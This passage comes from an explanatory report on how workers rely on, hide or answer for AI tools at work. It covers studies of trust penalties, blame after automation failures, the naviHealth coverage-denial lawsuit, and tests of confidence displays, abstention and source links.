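The second and third conditions produced nearly identical results, so Almog combined them.

| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer (all pictures) | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
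| First answer right | 55.3% | 56.1% (not a significant difference) |
| Final answer right | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Over 50 pictures, a worker whose AI use was visible switched to the AI's answer about two fewer times, and made about one more mistake, than a worker whose use was private. Workers whose use was visible spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but this did not make them more accurate. They were also no better at choosing which of the AI's answers to reject. Almog simulated cancelling 14 per cent of the private group's switches at random, and this lowered accuracy by about as much as visibility did.

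The specialist had instructions to score workers only on how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI. The workers knew this, yet they avoided the AI and so lowered the expected accuracy that was supposed to determine their score.

Almog expected the assurance about the workers' records to reduce the effect, but it made no detectable difference. Workers often said afterwards that the assurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

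Workers in Almog's study seem to have feared that using AI would make them look unsure of themselves. Almog let each worker choose whether public feedback on Upwork would praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. Only 12 per cent chose confidence when the feedback would not mention their AI use, compared with 26 per cent of workers who were told it would show whether they had used AI more than average.

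The workers marked other people down for using AI, just as they feared being marked down themselves. Almog asked 93 workers who returned for the second job to score 20 profiles, each showing a person's accuracy and AI use. They would later be paired with one of these people, probably someone they had scored highly, and would earn more if that person did well. An extra percentage point of accuracy added about 1 point to a score out of 100, while an extra percentage point of AI use took off 0.36. Three more switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a score slightly more than one more wrong answer did. AI use had a statistically significant effect on the scores that 70 of the evaluators gave, and 69 of those 70 gave lower scores to people who used it more.

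The evaluators had some reason to do this, because if two people finish with the same accuracy, the one who switched less was probably right more often without help. That would matter a lot in a job without AI, but the AI was available in the second job too.

Almog's model shows how such a penalty can distort a decision. In the model, a worker who wants to be as accurate as possible should switch to the AI's answer whenever they are less than 85 per cent sure of their own. If they expect an evaluator to treat each point of AI use as 0.36 points of lost accuracy, the threshold falls to 49 per cent (85 − 36). A worker who is 60 per cent sure will then keep their own answer even though the AI's is probably better. If the evaluator rewarded AI use instead, as an employer with a usage target might, the threshold would rise above 85 per cent and workers would give up answers they should have kept.

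The experiment is strong evidence that fear of looking bad can reduce the use of a good tool, because only the visibility of AI use differed between the first two conditions. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary jobs. Almog thinks it may be larger there, because managers judge staff on vaguer criteria. But it could also be smaller, because a manager who has worked with someone for years has more to judge them by than two percentages, and some managers want to see heavy AI use.

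### How managers and colleagues judge AI users

Samuel Meyers and Yochanan Bigman of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Roman Briker of the German business school WHU ran six studies of the managers' side, published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 392 full-time managers from the US, the UK and Canada played a game for real money.

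The researchers matched each manager with a worker who had produced a social media post and reported how many minutes it took. The managers never saw the post and learned only whether detection software had classified it as the worker's own writing, AI-generated or plagiarised. They then chose whether to rely on the reported time or pay to verify it.

A manager had an estimated 68 per cent chance of relying on the report if the worker had written the post, 24 per cent if an AI had generated it and 11 per cent if the worker had plagiarised it.

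The game's payoffs may have turned a small difference in managers' opinions into a larger difference in their behaviour. A manager earned $1.00 for verifying a report. Relying on it paid $1.50 if it was honest and nothing if the worker had exaggerated, so relying was the better bet only if the manager thought the chance of honesty was above two-thirds. A manager who put that chance at 70 per cent for people who wrote their own posts and 60 per cent for AI users would have relied on the first group and checked the second, despite thinking that most AI users were honest.

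AI also gives people more room to exaggerate how long their work took, because a post that took two minutes may look like half an hour's work. A manager can doubt someone's timesheet without doubting their work, but Dolan reports that AI users also scored lower on standard trust questionnaires, even after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the managers thought the worker was.

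The other studies tested whether circumstances at work changed the result. According to Dolan, managers who used AI themselves also trusted AI users less, and the importance of the task made no difference. בליזובסקי (2026), in *מחקר*, an article on the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that the penalty persisted when the employer merely allowed AI. The penalty stopped being statistically significant only when the employer explicitly encouraged AI, though a smaller penalty may have remained. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, writes that workers who use AI are trusted less even where employers actively encourage it, but the other two accounts contradict this.

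Tangermann quotes Bigman as saying that an employee may do better work with AI "yet still lose their manager's trust". The first experiment could not test this fully because the managers saw no work. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed all the reviewers the same code. Those who believed that an engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 per cent lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

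Workers seem to know that others may think less of them for using AI. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that Jessica Reif, a doctoral student at Duke University, became interested in the subject after talking to employees who hesitated to use AI because of how others might react, not because of problems with its output. In *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty For Using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found in four experiments with 4,439 people that AI users both expected and received worse judgements of their competence and motivation.

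An earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), describes some of these experiments. Participants thought employees who got help from AI were lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring task with money at stake, people who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate. This might mean the penalty will fade as more people use AI, but in Meyers's studies, managers who used AI also penalised it.

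The research company Charter surveyed 5,002 US desk workers who use AI (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*). About a third of managers and executives trusted AI more than their own judgement on work decisions, compared with 16 per cent of other staff. A manager can therefore trust AI and still think less of an employee who uses it.

### Hidden use

A worker can avoid the penalty by using AI secretly. In a large survey reported by Euronews (2025), 57 per cent of employees said they had hidden their use of AI at work. AMA's *Your Biggest AI Innovators Might Be Breaking the Rules* (2026), based on a survey of 1,365 professionals, describes rapid growth in the use of AI tools that employers have not approved.

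These surveys do not show how often people hide their use, because they count someone who once failed to mention using a chatbot the same as someone who conceals it every day. The true share could also be higher than 57 per cent, since people who hide AI use from their manager may not admit it in a survey. Almog cites research in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake.

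Social penalties are one likely reason workers hide their AI use. Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* says the penalty Reif and colleagues found can lead employees to conceal their use. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* describes research linking secrecy to mistrust of the organisation. Other workers may hide their use because they are breaking a rule, or because they fear that a manager who learns how much time they save will give them more work.

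Hidden AI use makes it harder for colleagues to decide which work to check. Suppose a team produces 20 reports, five of them drafted with AI, and a reviewer has time to trace the sources in only five. If the writers say which reports they drafted with AI, the reviewer can check all of those. Otherwise, a random choice of five will usually include only one or two of them. The employer also loses the chance to learn which tasks the AI handles badly, because its errors look like human mistakes.

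Disclosing AI use helps only if it changes what the reviewer does. In the document review study by Wiles and colleagues, telling managers that an AI tool had written the drafts did not help them catch more errors. An "AI-assisted" label would therefore have achieved little there unless it came with guidance on what to look for.

A worker who hides AI use can easily over-rely on it too. For example, an analyst who thinks the manager distrusts AI might secretly use a chatbot to write a market report. If the analyst is unsure about one of the figures, asking a colleague where it came from might reveal the chatbot, so the analyst leaves the figure in. At the error rates in the first example of the cost model, a colleague's check that was as good as the analyst's own and independent of it would cut the share of reports that still contain an error from 2% to 0.8%.

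The Euronews figures suggest that this combination is fairly common. Fifty-seven per cent of employees had hidden their use of AI, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes at work because they used AI without checking its output. If both figures describe the same employees, at least 13 per cent did both, though not necessarily in the same piece of work. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that half of employees had used AI instead of working with colleagues or supervisors, who might have noticed an error.

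The same analyst could under-rely on an approved tool. If the company's forecasting system records every override, the analyst may reject some of its correct forecasts to look independent, as Almog's freelancers did, and then accept a private chatbot's answer that nobody else will see. The analyst would look cautious in the company's records. In the worked example above, the worker went back to doing the task by hand because of a trust penalty, but a worker who can hide their AI use avoids the penalty and still saves the time.

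Fear of losing their jobs may make workers less likely to use AI output they doubt. In the Charter survey, executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use such output, although more executives said they usually or always checked AI output (81 per cent, compared with 71 per cent of workers). Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, thinks executives worry less about losing their jobs over a mistake. The survey did not establish the cause, and even if Elliott is right, fear does not help workers with errors they haven't noticed.

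### When avoiding AI is sensible

Not using AI counts as under-adoption only if the tool would have helped. When Gallup asked employees for the greatest barrier to AI at their workplace, 16 per cent chose an unclear use or benefit, 15 per cent legal or privacy risks and 11 per cent a lack of training. These are ordinary practical reasons, and some are good reasons not to use AI, though people may be reluctant to tell a pollster that they fear looking lazy.

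A tool may be worse than the person using it, at least in some cases. One in ten of the bail judges improved on the algorithm by overriding it, and the radiologists would have done better without the AI's help when its predictions were uncertain. Angelova and colleagues also cite research showing that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more.

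Checking can also take longer than doing the work. A lawyer might write a routine letter in 10 minutes. If an AI drafts it in one minute but the lawyer needs 12 minutes to check every name, date and sum against the file, using the AI adds three minutes. The AI could save time on a longer letter, or once the lawyer has learned which details it gets wrong.

An AI-generated draft may also take up more of its readers' time than it saves its writer. Tangermann describes the head of a recruitment company who received so many AI-generated messages from staff that she banned them for internal communication. Employees there who write their own messages are doing what their employer wants.

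Some workers are not allowed to share the data that the tool needs, or, like Ms Wu in Beijing, risk dismissal for sharing it. Melbourne Business School reports that almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, including uploading sensitive company information to public tools. A colleague who refused to upload such information might appear in the usage figures to be resisting AI.

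An employer therefore cannot tell from low use or frequent overrides whether a worker is making a mistake. Comparing the worker's results with the tool's would help, but it takes a lot of data. Angelova and colleagues had nearly 38,000 bail decisions and could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but they still could not reliably identify those judges.

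## Workers who answer for AI decisions they cannot change

Most of the workers described so far could reject an AI's answer. Others have to explain, carry out or supervise AI decisions that they have little or no power to change. These workers have few chances to rely on AI too much or too little, but they may still face an angry customer, a disciplinary meeting or a prosecutor.

### The moral crumple zone

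A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) used the term for people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. Blaming the human operator protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected because it could not work without them. The pilots also lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, which caused a stall. The pilots needed to point the nose down, but they kept raising it.

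The design of the aircraft made their mistake harder to correct. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right action, but whenever a pilot did it, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

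French investigators listed several causes, including the way the system gave feedback and the crew's training, but US news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model. The sensors on this plane had not yet been replaced.

Elish traces part of the problem to the rules. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 worked correctly, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed.

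The pilots did make a fatal error, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover. The case is therefore an example of people who were partly at fault taking more than their share of the blame. Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and the headlines about them, so it does not show how often this happens.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, a software error made the machine report that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so the technician delivered another. Newspapers and lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had already traced the cause by the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose. Operators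 seem more likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public at once and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver may have been watching a phone, and so may have been partly to blame. But Elish questions whether it is reasonable to employ someone to wait for a rare emergency, given how bad people are at it.

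Telling these workers that they are responsible may not help much. According to *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* in MIT Sloan Management Review, drivers in one study who trusted a self-driving system more were less likely to stay aware enough to take over from it. The drivers generally accepted that they were responsible, but their sense of being in control had no significant effect on whether they intended to take over when something went wrong.

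### Loan officers who invented reasons

Unlike the safety driver, who could have braked, loan officers at a large German bank could not override the AI system that approved or rejected every loan application. They still had to tell customers the decision and justify it. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes how researchers followed the officers from 2019 to 2025, as part of a field study that also covered recruitment and biotechnology.

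The system gave officers a few bullet points explaining each rejection, but many officers could not make sense of them. For example, it might cite an "unstable financial situation" when rejecting a customer with a steady income and no open loans. The officers feared that admitting their confusion would damage their standing as experts, so they gave customers familiar banking reasons, such as a weak credit history or stricter income requirements because of inflation, even when the system had not used them. The researchers call this *masking*.

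Bank officers' explanations of AI decisions they could not change often failed. Customers noticed when a reason did not fit their finances, and their follow-up questions exposed the officer's uncertainty. Some doubted whether the officer understood the decision at all, and some moved to another bank.

Masking is an error in how the officer explains the loan decision. It fits neither of the two errors in the usual account of reliance, because the officer does not make that decision. A customer who hears that the problem is a weak credit history may spend a year improving it, apply again, and be rejected for the original reason. The bank may also lose a chance to find faults in its system, because a customer who never hears the phrase "unstable financial situation" cannot dispute it, and the phrase could have been a clumsy description of a real risk or a plain mistake.

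An officer who wants to keep the customer's respect has few better options than inventing a reason, which might at least get the officer through the meeting. Reading out the bullet points invites questions that the officer cannot answer, and saying "the system decided and I don't know why" makes the officer look unnecessary.

Harvard Business Review's account is more convincing about what the officers did than about how it harmed the bank. It does not say how many officers masked or how many customers left. Customers who are refused a loan also have an obvious reason to try a competitor, whatever explanation they received. To measure the harm from masking, the researchers would have needed to compare these officers with others who passed on the system's reasons.

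Workers do not always try to hide the AI's part in a decision. The researchers also studied recruiters at a global consumer goods company between 2018 and 2022. These recruiters enthusiastically adopted a tool that used patterns in past employees' personality and performance data to predict how well candidates would suit the company. The researchers conclude that people's responses depend largely on whom they answer to and whom they have to convince. That could explain the contrast, because a rejected borrower wants a reason that makes sense for their own finances, while a hiring manager may welcome a score that seems objective.

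### Pressure to match a prediction at naviHealth

In other jobs, workers are officially allowed to depart from the AI's prediction but may be punished for doing so. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns naviHealth, which UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, bought in 2020. naviHealth was renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

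Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans as an alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. NaviHealth manages care for these plans' members after a hospital stay. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing them with a database of six million other patients.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated how insurers used these estimates. Their account, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describes Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying. According to the medical notes, she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that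 the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

STAT later reported, according to its summary for the Online Journalism Awards, that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm predicted, and that employees felt pressure to follow the predictions almost exactly or lose their jobs. Some had already complained that the technology was taking over their medical judgement.

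UnitedHealth disputes the central claim. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, says in the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the company does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. The spokesperson calls the tool "a guide" to the care a patient may need and says decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

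Both accounts could be partly true. A company can require its doctors to apply Medicare's criteria and also judge its staff by how closely stays match a prediction. Two days before Walter was denied care, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in arguing that Walter no longer qualified for it. This suggests the estimate influenced the decision but does not prove that the director would have decided differently without it.

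### What the reported percentages mean

Several widely circulated figures from this dispute measure different things. Two come from a lawsuit that Potter explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026). Another comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

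| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Internal naviHealth documents, reported by STAT | How close stays should be to the predicted length, as an overall target for 2023 |
| 90% | Allegation in the lawsuit | Share of appealed denials that were reversed |
| 0.2% | Allegation in the lawsuit | Share of patients who appealed |
| 10.9% to 22.7% | Senate staff report | Share of requests for care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealthcare refused, 2020 to 2022 |

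The 1 per cent target would leave little room for judgement. For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1 per cent is about four hours. If the target applied to the average across patients, a care coordinator with 50 such patients would have about eight extra days to divide among them. One patient who needed ten extra days would use up the allowance, unless others left early.

The 90 per cent figure is the share of appeals that succeeded, though many people quote it as the algorithm's error rate. If 100,000 patients received denials and 0.2 per cent of them appealed, 180 of the 200 appeals would succeed, and nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, although some may be too ill to do so. Potter reports that across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, more than 80 per cent of appeals against refused requests also succeeded.

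The Senate figures show a large rise in refusals, but not that nH Predict caused it. UnitedHealthcare was automating several parts of its process at the time. One model it tested led to more refusals, and according to the minutes of an internal committee, the increase was due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If that was correct, some of the new refusals were justified. The Senate staff still warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to "rubber-stamp" what an algorithm suggests, and recommended that Medicare's regulators expand their rules to prevent it.

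A target like naviHealth's would put more pressure on workers to follow the AI than the blame in the cost model described earlier. That model penalises an override only when the AI turns out to be right, whereas a target for matching predictions also penalises correct overrides. Suppose that a coordinator receives a penalty of 10 for departing from a prediction, and a penalty of 100 for wrongly ending a patient's stay if the patient appeals and wins. At the rates alleged in the lawsuit, that would happen in 0.18 per cent of cases. A coordinator who was certain that a prediction was wrong would then face an expected penalty of 0.18 for following it and 10 for departing from it.

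### Where the lawsuit stands

The case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation after Lokken, aged 91, fractured a leg and ankle. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The judge dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The remaining question is whether the company followed those documents when it allegedly used AI. The patients' lawyers argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that customers overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they had paid for.

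How naviHealth treated its staff has become part of the evidence. In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017 (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth had objected that some of the patients' requests rested on the "faulty premise" that it used nH Predict to decide coverage, a dispute the judge left for later. If the records show that the company disciplined coordinators for departing from the tool's predictions, UnitedHealth will find it harder to argue that the tool was only a guide.

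No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. UnitedHealth Group denied nearly all of them in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, and pointed out that the court had not approved the case as a class action. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients' lawyers have until 31 December 2026 to request that approval, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

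### Vendors who leave the checking to users

The instructions and warnings that a vendor supplies with its product can also affect who takes the blame. Axon sells software that drafts police reports from officers' body camera audio. Its guidance tells police departments to remind officers that they are responsible for the final decisions. In *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers* (Stanley, 2025), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, calls this kind of product a trap for the officers who use it.

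Stanley's clearest example is another Axon product, Policy Chat, which answers officers' questions about their department's rules. Axon advertises "Policy guidance in seconds" but also warns officers to "Always verify with the official policy source". The product's appeal is that officers don't have to search the manual, but an officer who follows the warning has to search it anyway. Stanley expects that most people will skip this check on a busy day, and that the officer will take the blame if the answer is wrong.

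How serious the contradiction is depends on the software's design. If the software shows the exact passage it relied on, an officer can verify an answer in a minute and still save time. If it gives only a summary, checking the answer may take as long as looking up the rule without the software.

Axon has a fair argument for making officers check their reports. The officer was at the scene and can recognise a false detail that the company could never detect. Officers can also correct the draft, so they have much more control than the German loan officers. But they may lack time if their department fills every minute the software saves with extra work. Stanley compares this to a factory speeding up its assembly line while telling workers to stay accurate and safe.

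Stanley also argues that designers should plan for the mistakes people predictably make. During the Second World War, the US lost more than 400 B-17 bombers in nearly identical crash landings, which investigators first blamed on the pilots. An army psychologist found that the levers for the landing gear and the wing flaps were close together and looked the same. Giving the levers differently shaped handles almost eliminated the problem.

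Axon has tried something similar in its report software, which can insert nonsense text that an officer has to find and remove. The ACLU doubts that this works well and says departments often leave the feature off. Even an officer who finds all the nonsense may miss a false statement that sounds plausible. The ACLU wants police to stop using AI for reports, but Stanley does not present figures on how often officers skip the check, and he accepts that individual users are sometimes to blame.

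A vendor's wording can also matter in court, as HeartWise's licensing agreement seems to have done in the Alabama case described earlier.

### Whether the worker always takes the blame

Workers do not always take the blame. The patients in the *Lokken* case sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiaries and named no individual employee. The company therefore had to answer in court for the results of following the predictions, even though a care coordinator there could in theory have been disciplined for departing from one.

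TRADESAFE, a US company that sells safety equipment, questioned 514 workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing and similar jobs for a September 2026 survey. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reports that each participant read a randomly assigned version of a scenario about a workplace safety procedure that contained a mistake. In one version a person had written the procedure, and in the other two an AI had drafted it, with or without a later review.

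| Who produced the procedure | Blamed company leaders or the safety department |
|---|---|
| A person | 49% |
| AI, with a review | 39% |
| AI, without a review | 56% |

When the unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, only 9 per cent blamed the employee who had handled the document, which is good evidence against the claim that people always blame the nearest worker. However, half of the 56 per cent blamed the safety department, whose staff are workers too and may have had little say in how the company used AI. The participants also judged the employer from a worker's point of view, and the managers who decide on discipline might see the accident differently.

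By contrast, in research cited by Patil and colleagues in their article on doctors, people considered the doctor more liable than the hospital or the vendor. The results may differ because a doctor makes a decision about a patient, while the employee in the survey only handled a document. Neither result shows how people would divide blame among a user, an employer and a developer if all three had contributed to the same error.

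Some workers blame the software instead. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* describes a company whose staff called their AI system Kevin and said "Kevin made a mistake" when something went wrong.

The most revealing result in the TRADESAFE survey may be the drop from 56 to 39 per cent when someone had reviewed the AI's draft. If about a third of the participants read each version, that drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller gap between the unreviewed draft and the one a person wrote could be. A review gives people someone else to blame, and it may protect the company's leaders even if the reviewer had no realistic chance of finding the mistake. The published results do not include the share who blamed the reviewer.

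Company leaders and safety professionals also gave different answers about whether reviews take place. Among participants who knew how their company produced its safety documents, 74 per cent of leaders said someone independently reviewed AI drafts before use, compared with 23 per cent of safety professionals. The two groups worked for different companies, so part of the gap may reflect real differences between workplaces. Only 18 per cent of all workers said their employer had a formal policy on who answers for an error in such a document. Without such a policy, a leader who wrongly believes the safety staff check every draft could blame them for missing an error in a document they never saw.

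## Changes to work, evaluation and law that reduce the conflict

An employer that tells staff to check every AI output can easily work out whether they have time. If a worker receives 40 outputs a day and a proper check takes 12 minutes, checking them all takes eight hours, which leaves no time for other work. An employer that allows only two hours has in effect decided that the worker will properly check 10 of the 40.

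### Checking by risk

The worker could instead fully check the eight outputs that are most likely to be wrong or could do the most damage, plus three of the other 32 chosen at random. These 11 checks would take 132 minutes.

The table compares this plan with three others over a month of 20 working days. It assumes that the AI is wrong on 10 per cent of the riskiest outputs and 1 per cent of the rest, and that a check finds 60 per cent of errors.

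| What the worker checks | Time per day | Errors that get through per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 22.4 |
| 11 outputs at random | 132 minutes | 18.7 |
| The 8 riskiest and 3 of the rest | 132 minutes | 12.4 |
| All 40 | 480 minutes | 9.0 |

Checking by risk prevents about three-quarters of the errors that full checking would, in just over a quarter of the time. But 29 outputs a day still go out unread, and about six a month will contain an error.

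The manager who sets the workload should accept that risk, preferably in writing, because only the manager can change it. A worker who followed the plan had no chance to find those six errors. If the employer blames the worker for them anyway, the plan saves time but leaves the conflict in place. The worker should still answer for skipping a planned check.

The main purpose of the three random checks is to show whether the "low-risk" outputs are still low-risk. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a worker will usually find one error or none in a month of these checks. If the rate rose to 10 per cent, the worker would find three or four. The checks are too few to distinguish 1 per cent from 2 per cent, and they show nothing useful if the worker picks the three easiest outputs.

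The plan depends on someone ranking the outputs correctly. It also does not suit work in which the law makes the signer responsible for every item. A judge is unlikely to excuse an invented case because the lawyer checked a sample of the citations. For such work, the employer has to allow more time or accept fewer outputs. Lower targets for AI use can help by removing outputs that nobody needed.

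### Confidence displays and warnings

A tool could make checking easier by showing which of its answers are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 graduates who did not work in medicine. Each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. Each of the other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words with the lowest model confidence.

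None of the displays made people more accurate. People answered correctly about 66 per cent of the time without a display and 62 to 65 per cent with one. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 per cent. Agreement rose by about the same amount when the AI was right (83 to 89 per cent) as when it was wrong (52 to 57 per cent), so the shading seems to have reduced under-reliance about as much as it increased over-reliance.

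Scoring each step had a different drawback. Participants who saw these scores searched the web on 25 per cent of the questions, compared with 34 per cent without a display, and were less likely to open the links provided. Some may have relied on the AI's estimate of its own reliability instead of checking.

A confidence score helps only if it is low when the answer is wrong, but language models often give wrong answers high scores. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and did not select answers for the quality of their scores. A model with more reliable confidence scores might give better results.

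General warnings have a similar weakness. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain text, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. The 400 participants solved logic problems or estimated quantities from pictures. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), all three changes reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

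A disclaimer on an AI tool may leave a worker worse off. Checking the tool's output still takes just as long, and the employer or vendor can later say the worker was warned.

### AI that declines to answer

McLaughlin and Spiess's model, described earlier, suggests that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation. Withholding it works as intended only if people then decide as they would have without the algorithm.

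In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once, and chose among three treatments. They worked through the first three cases without AI and the next six with an AI that estimated the likelihood of each cause. For half of the clinicians, the AI withheld its wrong estimates and displayed a message that it deferred to them.

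The table covers only the decisions where the AI's estimate was wrong, apart from about one in nine that the researchers included to imitate an imperfect system.

| | No AI | Estimate shown | Estimate withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

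Withholding the estimates eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatments but did not reduce the increase in missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the lack of an estimate as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it was not. The rise in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and only 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

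Even this partial success depended on the researchers knowing the true diagnoses, which they used to decide which estimates to withhold. A system in a hospital doesn't have the true diagnoses and has to predict which of its estimates are wrong, so it will show some wrong estimates and withhold more correct ones.

An AI that declines to answer some questions may also affect how people treat the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two decisions in the middle. Everyone received advice on the last two, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

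| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The drop in the second row could be due to chance. The rise in the first row came from preventing a decline. When self-rated experts started with a wrong answer, the two groups initially accepted the AI's advice at similar rates. Later, acceptance fell to 41 per cent among those who always received advice and was 67 per cent among those who did not always receive it.

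Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion. Their data support this as a partial explanation, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The experiment also could not test for changes in over-reliance, because the AI's advice was always good. People equally willing to accept advice from a worse tool would let more errors through.

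### Links to sources

Links to sources can help reduce both over-reliance and under-use. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered obscure yes-or-no questions with help from an AI. The researchers varied whether the AI's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
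|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| An explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree less with wrong answers and, if anything, more with right ones. But participants given only links opened one on only about 28 per cent of the questions, and some said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Links to irrelevant pages could therefore also make an answer seem more credible, though the sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate.

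People check more when the evidence is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could open two documents on the same screen. Sixty-four per cent opened both documents for every claim. Participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment does not show how much the evidence improved their decisions. The alternative to using the verdict was to "do more research", which had no downside for participants but would take time at work.

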